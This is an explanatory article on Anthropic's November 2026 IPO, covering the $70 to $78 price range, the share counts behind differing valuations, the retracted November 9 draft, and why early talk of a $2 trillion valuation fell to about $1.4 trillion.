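# Why Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price range came in below $2 trillion

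## What did Anthropic offer, and how does a share price become a valuation?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, founded in 2021, that makes the Claude models. On November 10, 2026, it launched its initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. It expected to sell the shares for $70 to $78 each. Most news reports converted that range into a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion for the whole company, well below the $2 trillion figure that had circulated since August.

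News reports gave different valuations. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave about $1.3 trillion, while Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026), in Fortune, gave up to $1.4 trillion. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, did its own calculation in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) and got as little as $916 billion. These figures could all be correct, because they start from the same two share prices but depend on how many shares are counted.

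### From confidential filing to first trade

To begin an IPO in the United States, a company files a prospectus describing its business, accounts and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It files the prospectus on Form S-1, which it amends as the terms of the sale settle. The first drafts can stay confidential, so the company can answer the SEC's questions before competitors see its accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft. It had not yet chosen a price or a number of shares, and it described the filing as an option to go public, subject to market conditions.

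By July, banks were arranging meetings between Anthropic's executives and prospective investors to gauge demand, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026). The company then hoped to list as early as October. Anthropic had not published a price, so any valuation that reached the press over the summer came from conversations like these or from guesswork, and was not binding on anyone.

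Anthropic's accounts became public on October 26. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left both dollar figures for the expected price blank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026) noted that they were still blank a week later in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company normally names its price as late as it can, when it knows the state of the market.

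Under the SEC procedure that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes, a company that began with a confidential draft must make its S-1 and all earlier drafts public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of presentations at which executives and bankers sell the offering to investors. Anthropic made its filings public on October 26 and opened its roadshow on November 10, the first day the rule allowed. That was one week after the midterm elections and in the middle of a steep fall in AI stocks. Anthropic could have waited for a calmer market.

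During the roadshow, the banks market the shares with a price range, which gives the provisional lowest and highest price per share. Investors tell the banks how many shares they would buy and at what price, and the banks record these orders in an order book. The orders are not yet purchases, because the company may not sell shares or even accept an offer to buy them until the SEC declares the registration effective. If investors want far more shares than are on offer, the company can raise the price, even above the top of the range, or sell more shares, or both. If demand is weak, it can cut the price or call off the offering.

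A price range is therefore partly a way to attract buyers, and a company may have good reason to set it a little low. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than people expect "allows investors to 'bid up' the IPO" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). Anthropic's order book seems to have filled quickly. By November 17 the company was steering investors towards the top of the range or beyond it, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026, The Next Web).

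On the evening of November 18, after the registration had become effective, Anthropic (2026) announced an offer price of $83 a share, the price IPO investors pay. Trading was due to begin on Nasdaq the next morning under the symbol ANT. The sale closed on November 20, when the buyers' money and the company's shares changed hands, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed the closing that day.

The SEC does not judge whether the price is fair when it consents to an offering, and the cover of the S-1 carries the standard warning that the regulator has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. The first trade, whose price usually gets the headlines, brings the company no money, because investors on the exchange are buying from other investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the amount Anthropic had raised did not change when its shares rose or fell after November 19.

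### The terms of November 10

Anthropic (2026) announced the offering, and its figures match the cover of the second amendment to its S-1, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The offering consisted of 825,000,000 shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic was selling 801,351,354 new shares, and existing stockholders were selling the other 23,648,646 and would keep the proceeds from those. At the top of the range, the sale would raise $64.35 billion, about $62.5 billion of it for Anthropic. At the bottom, it would raise $57.75 billion.

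At $74 a share, the midpoint of the range, the shares offered by existing holders were worth within $200 of $1.75 billion. Evidently someone chose the dollar amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. These shares made up under 3% of the offering, so almost all the money was meant for the company rather than for existing holders.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company at a small discount and resell them to investors. The underwriters also had a 30-day option to buy up to 123,750,000 more shares from Anthropic, exactly 15% of the base offering. Such options are standard and help to steady the price. The banks sell 15% more shares than the base offering contains, so they still owe investors some shares. If the price then rises, they use the option to get the missing shares from the company at the offer price. If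 it falls, they buy them on the market, which supports the price a little. If the banks used the full option at a price of $78, the sale would total $74 billion.

Individual investors were to get an unusually large share of the offering. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*, cites CNBC for a figure of about 20%, where 5% to 10% is typical. At $78 a share, that is nearly $13 billion of stock. They could buy Class A stock, which carries a claim on Anthropic's future profits and one vote per share, but those votes have limited power. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a Delaware legal form that requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose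 and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

Anthropic also arranged a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy a total of $26 billion of stock. All seven are strategic partners that supply Anthropic, directly or through others, with the chips and computing capacity its models run on. They were to receive Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A shares but no vote, and which generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an outsider. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that the deal depended on the IPO going through. Both closed on November 20. Together, the IPO and the placement could raise up to $90.4 billion at the top of the price range, or about $100 billion if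 the underwriters exercised their full option.

The seven investors' individual contributions are only partly public. Google put in about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to Zinner. AMD put in about $2.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). Reuters reported that TSMC would invest at most $1 billion across Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Given the seven's total, Micron, Microsoft and Nvidia must together have supplied at least about $11.5 billion.

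Some of this money had already been promised. AMD had pledged in July to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and its purchase falls within that pledge. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion of financing on certain conditions, and Zinner found that its purchase cut the remainder to $10 billion. So nearly half of the placement, $12.5 billion out of $26 billion, fulfilled earlier commitments. Anthropic still benefits, because cash is worth more than a conditional promise, but the $26 billion is a weaker sign of new enthusiasm than it looks.

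The commitment is also a weaker sign about the price, because the seven companies agreed to spend a fixed number of dollars whatever the IPO price turned out to be. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that their $26 billion buys 351.4 million shares at the $74 midpoint and only 313.3 million at $83. Agreeing to those terms shows that a buyer wants to own some of Anthropic, but not what it thinks a share is worth. At the top of the range, close to 29% of the money would have come from companies that had in effect agreed not to negotiate the price, which left the negotiating to the institutions in the order book.

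### The draft that reached the banks on November 9

On Monday, November 9, the evening before the launch, somebody at Anthropic mistakenly sent bankers a copy of the filing with slightly different terms. It listed about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, for up to $69.3 billion. Within hours, Anthropic sent a second email saying that the pricing details were inaccurate and an updated filing would come later. Reuters saw the emails, and Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026) relayed its account. The version that Anthropic filed the next morning had about 42 million fewer shares and a top price $2 lower, which reduced the maximum by some $5 billion. The bottom of the range stayed at $70 and the private placement at $26 billion.

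Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish which figures had been wrong. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company's outside lawyers had sent the banks the wrong documents. Parekh, formerly of Goldman Sachs, relays another theory from Wall Street, that the first set of numbers looked likely to beat the $75 billion record the rocket company SpaceX had set in June, and that something went wrong in the communications about it.

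Reuters' more exact count for the draft was 866.7 million shares, which at $75, the midpoint of the draft's range, comes to almost exactly $65 billion. A typing error would be unlikely to produce such a round sum. The draft looks much more like a complete alternative version of the deal, in which Anthropic aimed to raise $65 billion from the public, and that fits the report about the wrong documents. We can't tell from the figures whether the company had dropped this version weeks earlier or that same afternoon.

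The figures also give some support to the theory that Anthropic wanted to avoid breaking SpaceX's $75 billion record. If the draft included the usual 15% option for the underwriters, its maximum was $79.7 billion, while the maximum under the filed terms was $74 billion. But no named source has backed the theory, and the November 18 sale exceeded $75 billion even without the option, so if Anthropic did want to avoid the record, it soon changed its mind.

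The episode matters less to the valuation than the attention it got would suggest. An extra $2 at the top of the range would have added around $36 billion to a figure of $1.41 trillion, which is almost $600 billion short of $2 trillion. The causes of most of that gap were in place before anybody pressed "send" on Monday evening.

### Two share counts, two valuations

A valuation is the share price times the number of shares. Imagine a company that will have 100 shares after its IPO and sells six of them to the public at $10 each. Investors have paid $60, but newspapers will report a valuation of $1,000, which assumes that the other 94 shares are also worth $10 each. If all the owners tried to sell at once, they would get less than that. In Anthropic's IPO, the 825 million shares on offer were also about 6% of the total that would exist afterwards.

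Now suppose the same company has promised its staff another 22 shares. They do not exist yet, but they will, and each of the present 100 shares will then be a smaller slice of the business. Should one count them? If not, the company is worth $1,000. If so, it is worth $1,220. Both numbers are in common use and they have different names. Market capitalization is the share price times the shares now outstanding. The fully diluted valuation is the share price times all the shares, including those that staff options and restricted stock will create. (An option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. Restricted stock units are promises of shares that the employee receives after staying for a certain time or meeting some other condition.)

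At most large companies the difference is a few percent and few people account for it, but at Anthropic it is much larger. Bot Mutiny took the counts from the filing, which lists 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering, another 1,774,342,693 under options, and about 1,073,700,000 under restricted stock units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) found the same number of options in the final prospectus. It values the staff's options and restricted stock at $232.5 billion at the offer price, which is about $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees.

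Dividing each reported valuation by the share price gives the share count behind it. At $78 a share, a valuation of $1.41 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, while the $1.02 trillion that some other outlets reported implies about 13 billion. The smaller number is clearly the count of outstanding shares, and the larger is some version of the fully diluted count.

| Which shares | How many | Value at $70 | Value at $78 |
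|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the IPO | 13.09 billion | $0.92 trillion | $1.02 trillion |
| The same, plus staff options and restricted stock | 15.93 billion | $1.12 trillion | $1.24 trillion |
| Fully diluted, as implied by most press reports | about 18 billion | $1.26 trillion | $1.41 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure leaves out options and restricted stock, which explains only part of the gap between it and the $1.4 trillion figure. This is the usual explanation, and both Dina and Parekh give it. But adding the options and restricted stock brings the count to only 15.93 billion shares (the middle row), about 2.1 billion fewer than the reported valuation requires.

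Amazon is the most likely source of most of those shares. It had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and Cape Fear Advisors put Amazon's claim at 1.84 billion shares. The private placement, roughly 350 million shares at the midpoint, would about cover the rest. This works only if the count of 13.09 billion excludes both. Bot Mutiny could not determine whether it excludes the placement, so the reconstruction is only plausible, though its total is within 1% of what the press figures require.

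For most purposes here, the fully diluted valuation is the right one. Staff and Amazon already had their claims on the day of the IPO, and an investor who ignores them will overestimate how much of Anthropic each share buys. The full count is slightly too high, because employees have to pay the company to exercise their options. Market capitalization is the figure that stock exchanges and data services quote, so it is the natural basis for comparing Anthropic with companies already on the market.

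Valuations are comparable only if they count shares the same way. Anthropic's last private valuation, the company value implied by the price investors paid in a funding round before the IPO, was $965 billion in May. Private valuations normally count all shares, including options, so the comparable figure at $70 a share, the bottom of the IPO range, is $1.26 trillion. Counting only outstanding shares gives $0.92 trillion, which could make that price look like a loss for the May investors. The price needed to reach $2 trillion also depends on the share count. It would have been about $111 on all 18 billion shares, or about $153 on the 13 billion outstanding, and people who used the $2 trillion figure rarely said which count they meant.

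The withdrawn draft may also have influenced one valuation estimate. Bot Mutiny noticed that Secfi, a firm that advises startup employees on their stock, gave a range of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion. No price up to $78 yields $1.45 trillion on any of the share counts above, but $80 a share on 18 billion shares gives $1.44 trillion, or slightly more with the unrounded count.

### What a revenue multiple measures

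Investors judge whether a $1.41 trillion valuation is high by comparing it with what the company earns. Anthropic was spending heavily and had little steady profit, so they mostly used its revenue. A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. A company worth $1 billion with yearly revenue of $100 million has a multiple of 10.

"Yearly revenue" is hard to pin down when a company is growing fast. A startup might take in $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on, up to $12 million in December, for a total of $78 million. Its run-rate revenue in December, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, is twelve times $12 million, or $144 million. If investors value the startup at $1.44 billion, they are paying 10 times its run rate and more than 18 times its actual revenue for the year. Both multiples are correct, but using the lower one means assuming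 that sales will stay at December's level for at least a year. If sales keep growing, even the run rate will be lower than next year's revenue, so some investors prefer to divide by a forecast of that revenue instead.

Anthropic resembled this startup but was far larger. Nolan reported from the amended filing that its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, of which $16.96 billion came in the third quarter. Parekh divided the fully diluted valuation by the run rate and got about 17 at the top of the price range and under 16 at the bottom. Most commentators used those multiples. Using the third quarter's revenue times four, about $68 billion, raises the multiple at the top to nearly 21. Dividing the market capitalization at $70 a share by the October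 run rate gives about 11. All of these multiples describe the same offering in the same week, so a revenue multiple means little unless one knows which valuation and which revenue it uses.

A revenue multiple also leaves out costs, which are the main point of dispute in valuing AI companies. There are two kinds, which are easy to confuse. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and Google and Microsoft do a great deal of it. Anthropic mostly rents, and takes on computing commitments, which are contracts that oblige it to pay for computing capacity and infrastructure in future years. One company's commitment often pays for another's capital spending. By the time of the IPO, Anthropic had disclosed nearly $900 billion of these commitments, with Amazon and Google among the partners, which is about eleven years of revenue even at October's run rate.

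## Where did the $2 trillion figure come from?

The figure became public on August 13, when the Financial Times reported that six of Anthropic's existing investors expected it to list in October at $2 trillion or more. Anthropic had not proposed the number, and several of the investors said senior executives had not settled on a target even in private. *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* (Dina, 2026) notes that the estimate came from the investors' own models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* (2026) adds that those models drew largely on the company's recent growth.

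The backers spoke of more than doubling May's private valuation of $965 billion, so they most likely meant $2 trillion fully diluted.

### What the bankers said

In public, at least, others gave the figure before bankers did, though later coverage often credited it to bankers, with some justification. Before SpaceX's IPO in June, Pau and Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter* that banks competing for the work expected Anthropic to raise more than $60 billion, a forecast of the sale's size rather than the company's value. On August 20, a week after the Financial Times story, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic expected to match or beat the size of SpaceX's sale, which had raised $75 billion at first and $86.2 billion with the underwriters' option. Bloomberg's text, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record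 IPO size or top it* (2026), adds that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, had led investor briefings that avoided the question of valuation.

Bankers first appear in the coverage on August 21, in a New York Times report that relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. Accounts of that report differ on whether the bankers gave the $2 trillion figure themselves. According to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*, they told potential investors that the offering could value Anthropic at about $2 trillion. Gulf News' *Anthropic market debut could break SpaceX IPO record* (2026) reports that they spoke of raising "more than $100 billion" and presents $2 trillion as the valuation such a sale could imply. The Times' own summary line, reproduced in AInauten's *Anthropic Could Aim to Raise $100 Billion in Blockbuster I.P.O*, attributes the $2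 trillion to the bankers.

Bankers reportedly used the number with investors, but none of these reports describes a banker proposing it before the backers did. The order of publication doesn't prove who thought of it first, because banks had been arranging meetings with investors since July and either side could have got the number from the other.

The size of the sale also doesn't determine the value of the company. Raising $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion means selling 5% of the shares, but a company can raise the same amount at a lower valuation by selling more of them. Anthropic's November terms could have raised about $100 billion in all, close to the amount in the August reports, but at a valuation of $1.41 trillion, far below the one reported.

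The $2 trillion figure began as a forecast by six owners, but later reports tended to leave that out and presented it as the company's goal or as a general expectation. By September 12, a Reuters story that ran as The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeking up to $100 billion in a sale that could value it at around $2 trillion. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said there had been reports that Anthropic would "aim for" $2 trillion. By October 1, Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Anthropic targets pre-Thanksgiving IPO launch, despite warning of AI's 'existential risks'* that people expected more than $2 trillion, without saying who did. Anthropic was in a poor position to correct these reports. TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward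 the largest IPO ever* (2026) explains that the company's June filing had put it in a quiet period, which limited what it could say about its finances.

On October 1, Bloomberg reported that some prospective investors thought a fair valuation might be $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, according to 李's article *Anthropic被曝冲刺感恩节前2万亿估值IPO，最快11月中路演* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. As possible buyers, these investors would gain from a low price, and $2 trillion was the highest valuation they mentioned.

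### Multiplying a forecast

The day after the Financial Times story, Reuters published Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, which described how Wall Street was arriving at such numbers. Four sources told Wang that bankers and investors were applying revenue multiples to forecasts, and two people familiar with the company's finances said Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028.

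The valuer forecasts a company's revenue for some future year, then picks listed companies that seem similar and divides their market value by their revenue to get a multiple. The valuer multiplies the forecast by that multiple, usually after lowering the multiple because a buyer today has to wait for the future revenue, which may never arrive. (Strictly, Wang's sources used enterprise value, which is the value of a company's shares plus its debts minus its cash.) Looking two years ahead is unusual, but backers of the chip company Cerebras cited its expected 2028 revenue before it listed in 2026, and projections for SpaceX ran to 2029.

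A $2 trillion valuation looks very different depending on the revenue beneath it.

| Revenue measure | Amount | Multiple at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue received in 2025 | $4.6 billion | about 435 |
| Run rate disclosed in May 2026 | $47 billion | 43 |
| Run rate at the end of July 2026 | $65 billion | 31 |
| Run rate that backers expected by the end of 2026 | $100–120 billion | 17–20 |
| Forecast revenue for 2028 | $190–200 billion | about 10 |

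The six backers seem to have worked mostly from the run rate they expected at the end of 2026, so Stanciuc (2026) went a little too far in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe’s largest listing in decades* by calling the 2028 forecast the assumption on which the whole price rested. In May, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, just over 20 times its run rate of $47 billion. Applying the same multiple to an expected run rate of $100 billion gives about $2 trillion.

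The Financial Times also quoted an investor who gave a higher figure. With Anthropic growing 800% a year, this person said, "at the incredibly low end they would trade at 30 times", which would make it a $3 trillion company. Thirty times revenue gives $3 trillion only if revenue is $100 billion, which Anthropic had not reached. The same multiple gives $1.95 trillion on July's run rate. It gives $1.41 trillion on $47 billion, Anthropic's latest published figure when the investor spoke, so more than half of the $3 trillion depended on growth that had yet to happen. The $1.41 trillion also happens to be the top of November's range.

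Suppose an investor relies on the 2028 revenue forecast, buys shares at a $2 trillion valuation in late 2026, and wants a return of 15% a year. Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.6 trillion two years later, or 13 to 14 times the forecast revenue. The investor therefore needs Anthropic to meet the forecast and other investors to pay that high multiple when it does.

### Why $2 trillion looked modest to the backers

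Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was over $11.5 billion, nearly fifteen times the $787 million of a year earlier. Its revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion seven months later. Hardly any company of this size has grown so fast, and a valuation based on last year's sales will be out of date within weeks.

Other AI stocks were also more expensive relative to revenue. The software company Palantir and the cloud provider Nebius had traded in 2026 at about 55 times revenue, and investors cited by the Financial Times used them as a guide because no direct American competitor was listed. Wang put Palantir at 53 times expected 2026 revenue, and both SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare at 41.6 times. Dina argued that at 43 times its May run rate Anthropic would be cheaper than companies growing far more slowly. The comparison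 mixes a run rate with revenue forecast for a calendar year, but using calendar-year revenue for Anthropic too would strengthen the backers' case. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only keeps October's pace, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, and $2 trillion is about 37 times that.

SpaceX had gone public in June at $1.77 trillion, so a listing of nearly this size had already found buyers. In late August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that the company put its total addressable market, everything its possible customers might spend, at $30 trillion. The 2028 forecast is under 1% of that. Although this makes the forecast look cautious, a huge market is no evidence that one company will capture even 1% of it.

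The backers could also point to actual purchases. Over the summer, investors who could not buy shares from Anthropic bought them from employees and early investors on the secondary market. Quartz (2026) reported in July that trades on the platform Caplight implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, up 550% in a year, and that the brokerage Rainmaker Securities confirmed trades at that level. Some people offered to exchange their homes for stock. Investors who bought at a $1.2 trillion valuation, knowing they could not easily resell their shares, might well pay more for shares listed on an exchange, especially after another strong quarter.

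This evidence is weaker than it looks because very few shares changed hands. Rainmaker's chief executive said deals rarely closed because "no one's selling". With so few sellers, the few most eager buyers set the price, but an IPO of $60 billion or more also has to attract thousands of less eager ones. Many trades also went through pooled vehicles, sometimes with steep fees, and Anthropic told the public to assume that such indirect purchases were invalid. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early backer, called secondary valuations a "noisy signal" in The Next Web's *Anthropic is now worth $1.2 trillion on paper*. In roughly April, secondary trades implied a valuation of about $1 trillion, but the investors who put in $65 billion in May paid a slightly lower price, even though revenue was rising.

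### The profits it would take

Critics started from profit instead of revenue. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, compared Anthropic with the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. The average company traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times the next year's. At those multiples, Anthropic would need yearly profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be worth $2 trillion. Amazon's last full-year profit was $77.7 billion. Anthropic was expecting its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million before interest and taxes.

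The two sides disagreed less than these figures suggest. If Anthropic reaches its 2028 forecast and keeps 30% of that revenue as net profit, it will earn about $59 billion, the lower of Gerut's two thresholds. Alphabet's latest yearly profit was about 33% of revenue and Apple's about 27%. The backers were therefore assuming that within about two years Anthropic would triple its July run rate and be as profitable as the best established technology companies, and they wanted buyers to pay for that in advance. Rolfes listed some of the conditions for this. Anthropic's margins, which he estimated at 44%, had to reach 70%, customers had to stay when a competitor released a better model, and the company had to have cash left after paying for the next generation of computing. At the time, he took the company's value to be $965 billion, the valuation at which investors had last bought shares.

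A stronger objection is that the choice of comparison companies pushes the valuation up, since Wang describes Palantir as one of Wall Street's priciest stocks. Among companies already worth more than $2 trillion, Nvidia was valued at about 23 times its latest yearly revenue and Alphabet and Apple at about 11 times, according to Gerut's figures. None of them was growing as fast as Anthropic, but these multiples show what investors were paying for companies of that size.

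A comparison with OpenAI, the nearest equivalent, also suggested a lower valuation. OpenAI's shares traded on Caplight at a valuation of $908 billion, about 22 times its run rate of $41.3 billion by one outside estimate. Applying the same multiple to Anthropic's July run rate gives $1.43 trillion. Some premium over OpenAI was reasonable, because Caplight saw about five would-be buyers of Anthropic shares for every two of OpenAI's, but a $2 trillion valuation required a premium of 40%.

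In early October, an independent research firm valued Anthropic at only $150 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Research Firm Calls Anthropic's Upcoming IPO 'Unprecedented Test of Investor Gullibity'* (2026). Tiarsmith (2026), in *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility*, explains that the firm's analyst calculated the growth needed to justify $2 trillion, found it close to impossible, and concluded that the company could be overvalued by as much as 93%. This method is a good way to show what a price assumes, but the $150 billion figure was a less useful guide to the IPO price than the backers' number. It was less than a sixth of the valuation at which professional investors had invested in May, and no holder was offering to sell at anything like it.

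### Owners as witnesses

The six backers stood to gain if others believed them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Investors Think It's Worth $2 Trillion* sarcastically called the $3 trillion variant "a totally unbiased figure". An owner who tells a reporter that the shares are worth $2 trillion risks nothing, and may draw in buyers who see $1.5 trillion as a bargain. Investors in OpenAI could also benefit. Evan Schlossman, whose fund holds a stake in that company, told Gerut that the valuation was "exciting" news for him, since strong demand for Anthropic would suggest a similar market for OpenAI.

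Enthusiasm about Anthropic had already inflated at least one estimate of its revenue. On July 23, Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, an early investor in Anthropic, praised its growth and shared outside data that put its run rate at $74.1 billion. The actual run rate at the end of July was $65 billion. Benioff may not have meant to mislead anyone, but an investor who multiplied the higher number by 30 would have overvalued Anthropic by more than $270 billion.

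Still, private investors usually see more of a company's finances than the public does, so the backers' estimate is decent evidence of what well-informed optimists hoped for and how much growth they expected. It is much weaker evidence of the price at which Anthropic could sell tens of billions of dollars of stock, because nobody had yet placed an order. Holders' reluctance to sell at $1.2 trillion is better evidence than their statements because it meant turning down money, though Anthropic's opposition to indirect sales may have kept some of them from selling.

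The prospective buyers in Bloomberg's October report were more credible sources, but by then they had been reading about the $2 trillion figure for seven weeks, and it may partly have influenced their range. In August, David Merkel of the investment firm Aleph Investments had told Wang that Anthropic could get a $2 trillion valuation, but wondered "if it would stay there over time".

Some backers remained optimistic. On October 15, Tully (2026), in *An early Anthropic backer predicts a $2.4 trillion IPO pop, topping SpaceX*, reported one venture capitalist's forecast that a jump in early trading would value the company at $2.4 trillion. Eight days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026) cited a Reuters report that some investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

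## Why had the figure fallen to about $1.5 trillion before the sell-off?

On October 14, Anthropic held an investor day at its San Francisco headquarters, where its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Krishna Rao met a group made up mostly of its most prominent investors. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some of those present discussed a valuation of around $1.5 trillion (Vinn and Sen, 2026, *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*). Reuters reported this on October 15, the same day as the forecast of $2.4 trillion.

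Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue had risen 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, and that it had made an adjusted profit. Some investors were disappointed because revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, even though few companies grow 45% in three months.

Weinberg reported in The Information's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that some attendees left the meeting expecting that Anthropic would have to restrain its valuation target. A Chinese summary of that report, 杨's *Anthropic估值预期承压* on Wallstreetcn, adds that some prospective investors thought the figure might have to go below $1.5 trillion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion as Major Investors Balk* (2026) later put the valuation under discussion after the briefing at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

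The $1.5 trillion figure had appeared before the briefing. On October 1, a Wallstreetcn headline described a feverish Silicon Valley asking for $2 trillion and a cooler Wall Street willing to accept only $1.5 trillion. So the briefing probably persuaded more people of a view that some cautious investors already held.

AI stocks were also falling. On the day of the Reuters report, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, dropped sharply. The data center operator SB Energy had delayed its IPO in September, and the nuclear technology company Holtec had withdrawn its own. October was the Nasdaq's worst month since March 2025, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *投资者准备应对Anthropic估值下跌，称1.5万亿美元是“牵强”* (2026). Some of the cut might have happened even if Anthropic's results had been excellent.

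### How slower growth leads to $1.5 trillion

Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, because the same increase in sales is a smaller percentage of a larger base. But Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollar terms. On the figures investors had in October, its quarterly revenue rose by $6.9 billion between the first quarter and the second, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then by $5.2 billion in the third.

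Investors could also calculate that growth had slowed during the summer. Quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year, barely above the $65 billion run rate Anthropic had reached by the end of July. The actual run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion. Anthropic had added about $3 billion a month in August and September, after gaining $18 billion between the May disclosure and the end of July.

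This was a problem for anyone who had reached $2 trillion by multiplying the run rate expected at the end of the year. To get from $71 billion to $100 billion by December, Anthropic had to grow about 12% a month, but it had grown only 4% to 5% a month in August and September. Applying May's multiple of just over 20 to revenue Anthropic already had gives a valuation of $1.46 trillion using the September run rate, or $1.38 trillion using the third quarter's revenue times four. These results are close to the $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion that Bloomberg reported, so the October figure looks like the August one without the expected growth. However, nobody is on record as having done this calculation in October.

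杨 gives several reasons for the slowdown. A surge in demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had driven the second quarter's jump. Since then, OpenAI had been using lower prices to compete for business customers, and Google, Meta and the makers of open models had released new products. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from distillation, in which other companies train their own models on the output of Anthropic's. That is around $1 billion a quarter, and Anthropic expected this revenue to shrink before the end of the year.

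Jeffrey Favuzza, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said at the time that Wall Street probably expected a run rate of at least $80 billion and hoped for more than $105 billion by the end of the year. Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) reported on November 10 that Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion on October 31, up $10 billion in a month, so the company was only about a month behind the first figure. Two more months at October's growth rate would take it to about $105 billion. One good month isn't enough to establish a trend, and neither are two slow ones, but the investors who met on October 14 had seen only the slow months.

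Peers argued in The Information's newsletter (*Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?*) that Anthropic was beginning to look as if it had waited too long to go public. An earlier sale might well have fetched more. But buyers in September would have paid for growth that was already fading, before quarterly results revealed it, so Anthropic would have gained largely at their expense.

### What investors knew in October

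Later coverage often explains the fall with figures that became public only afterward. The dates are also puzzling, because newspapers were quoting Anthropic's prospectus in September, but the public version is dated October 26.

The press reports quoted a confidential draft of the prospectus. Reuters saw a copy in September, according to *Exclusive-Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026). Fortune's *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) described the document as leaked. It may have been a later version than the one Anthropic submitted in June.

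The draft showed that Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, with two customers supplying almost a quarter of it. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the operating loss had widened from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion. Anthropic had spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than its entire revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) shows that the second quarter's revenue of about $11.5 billion was also public by then.

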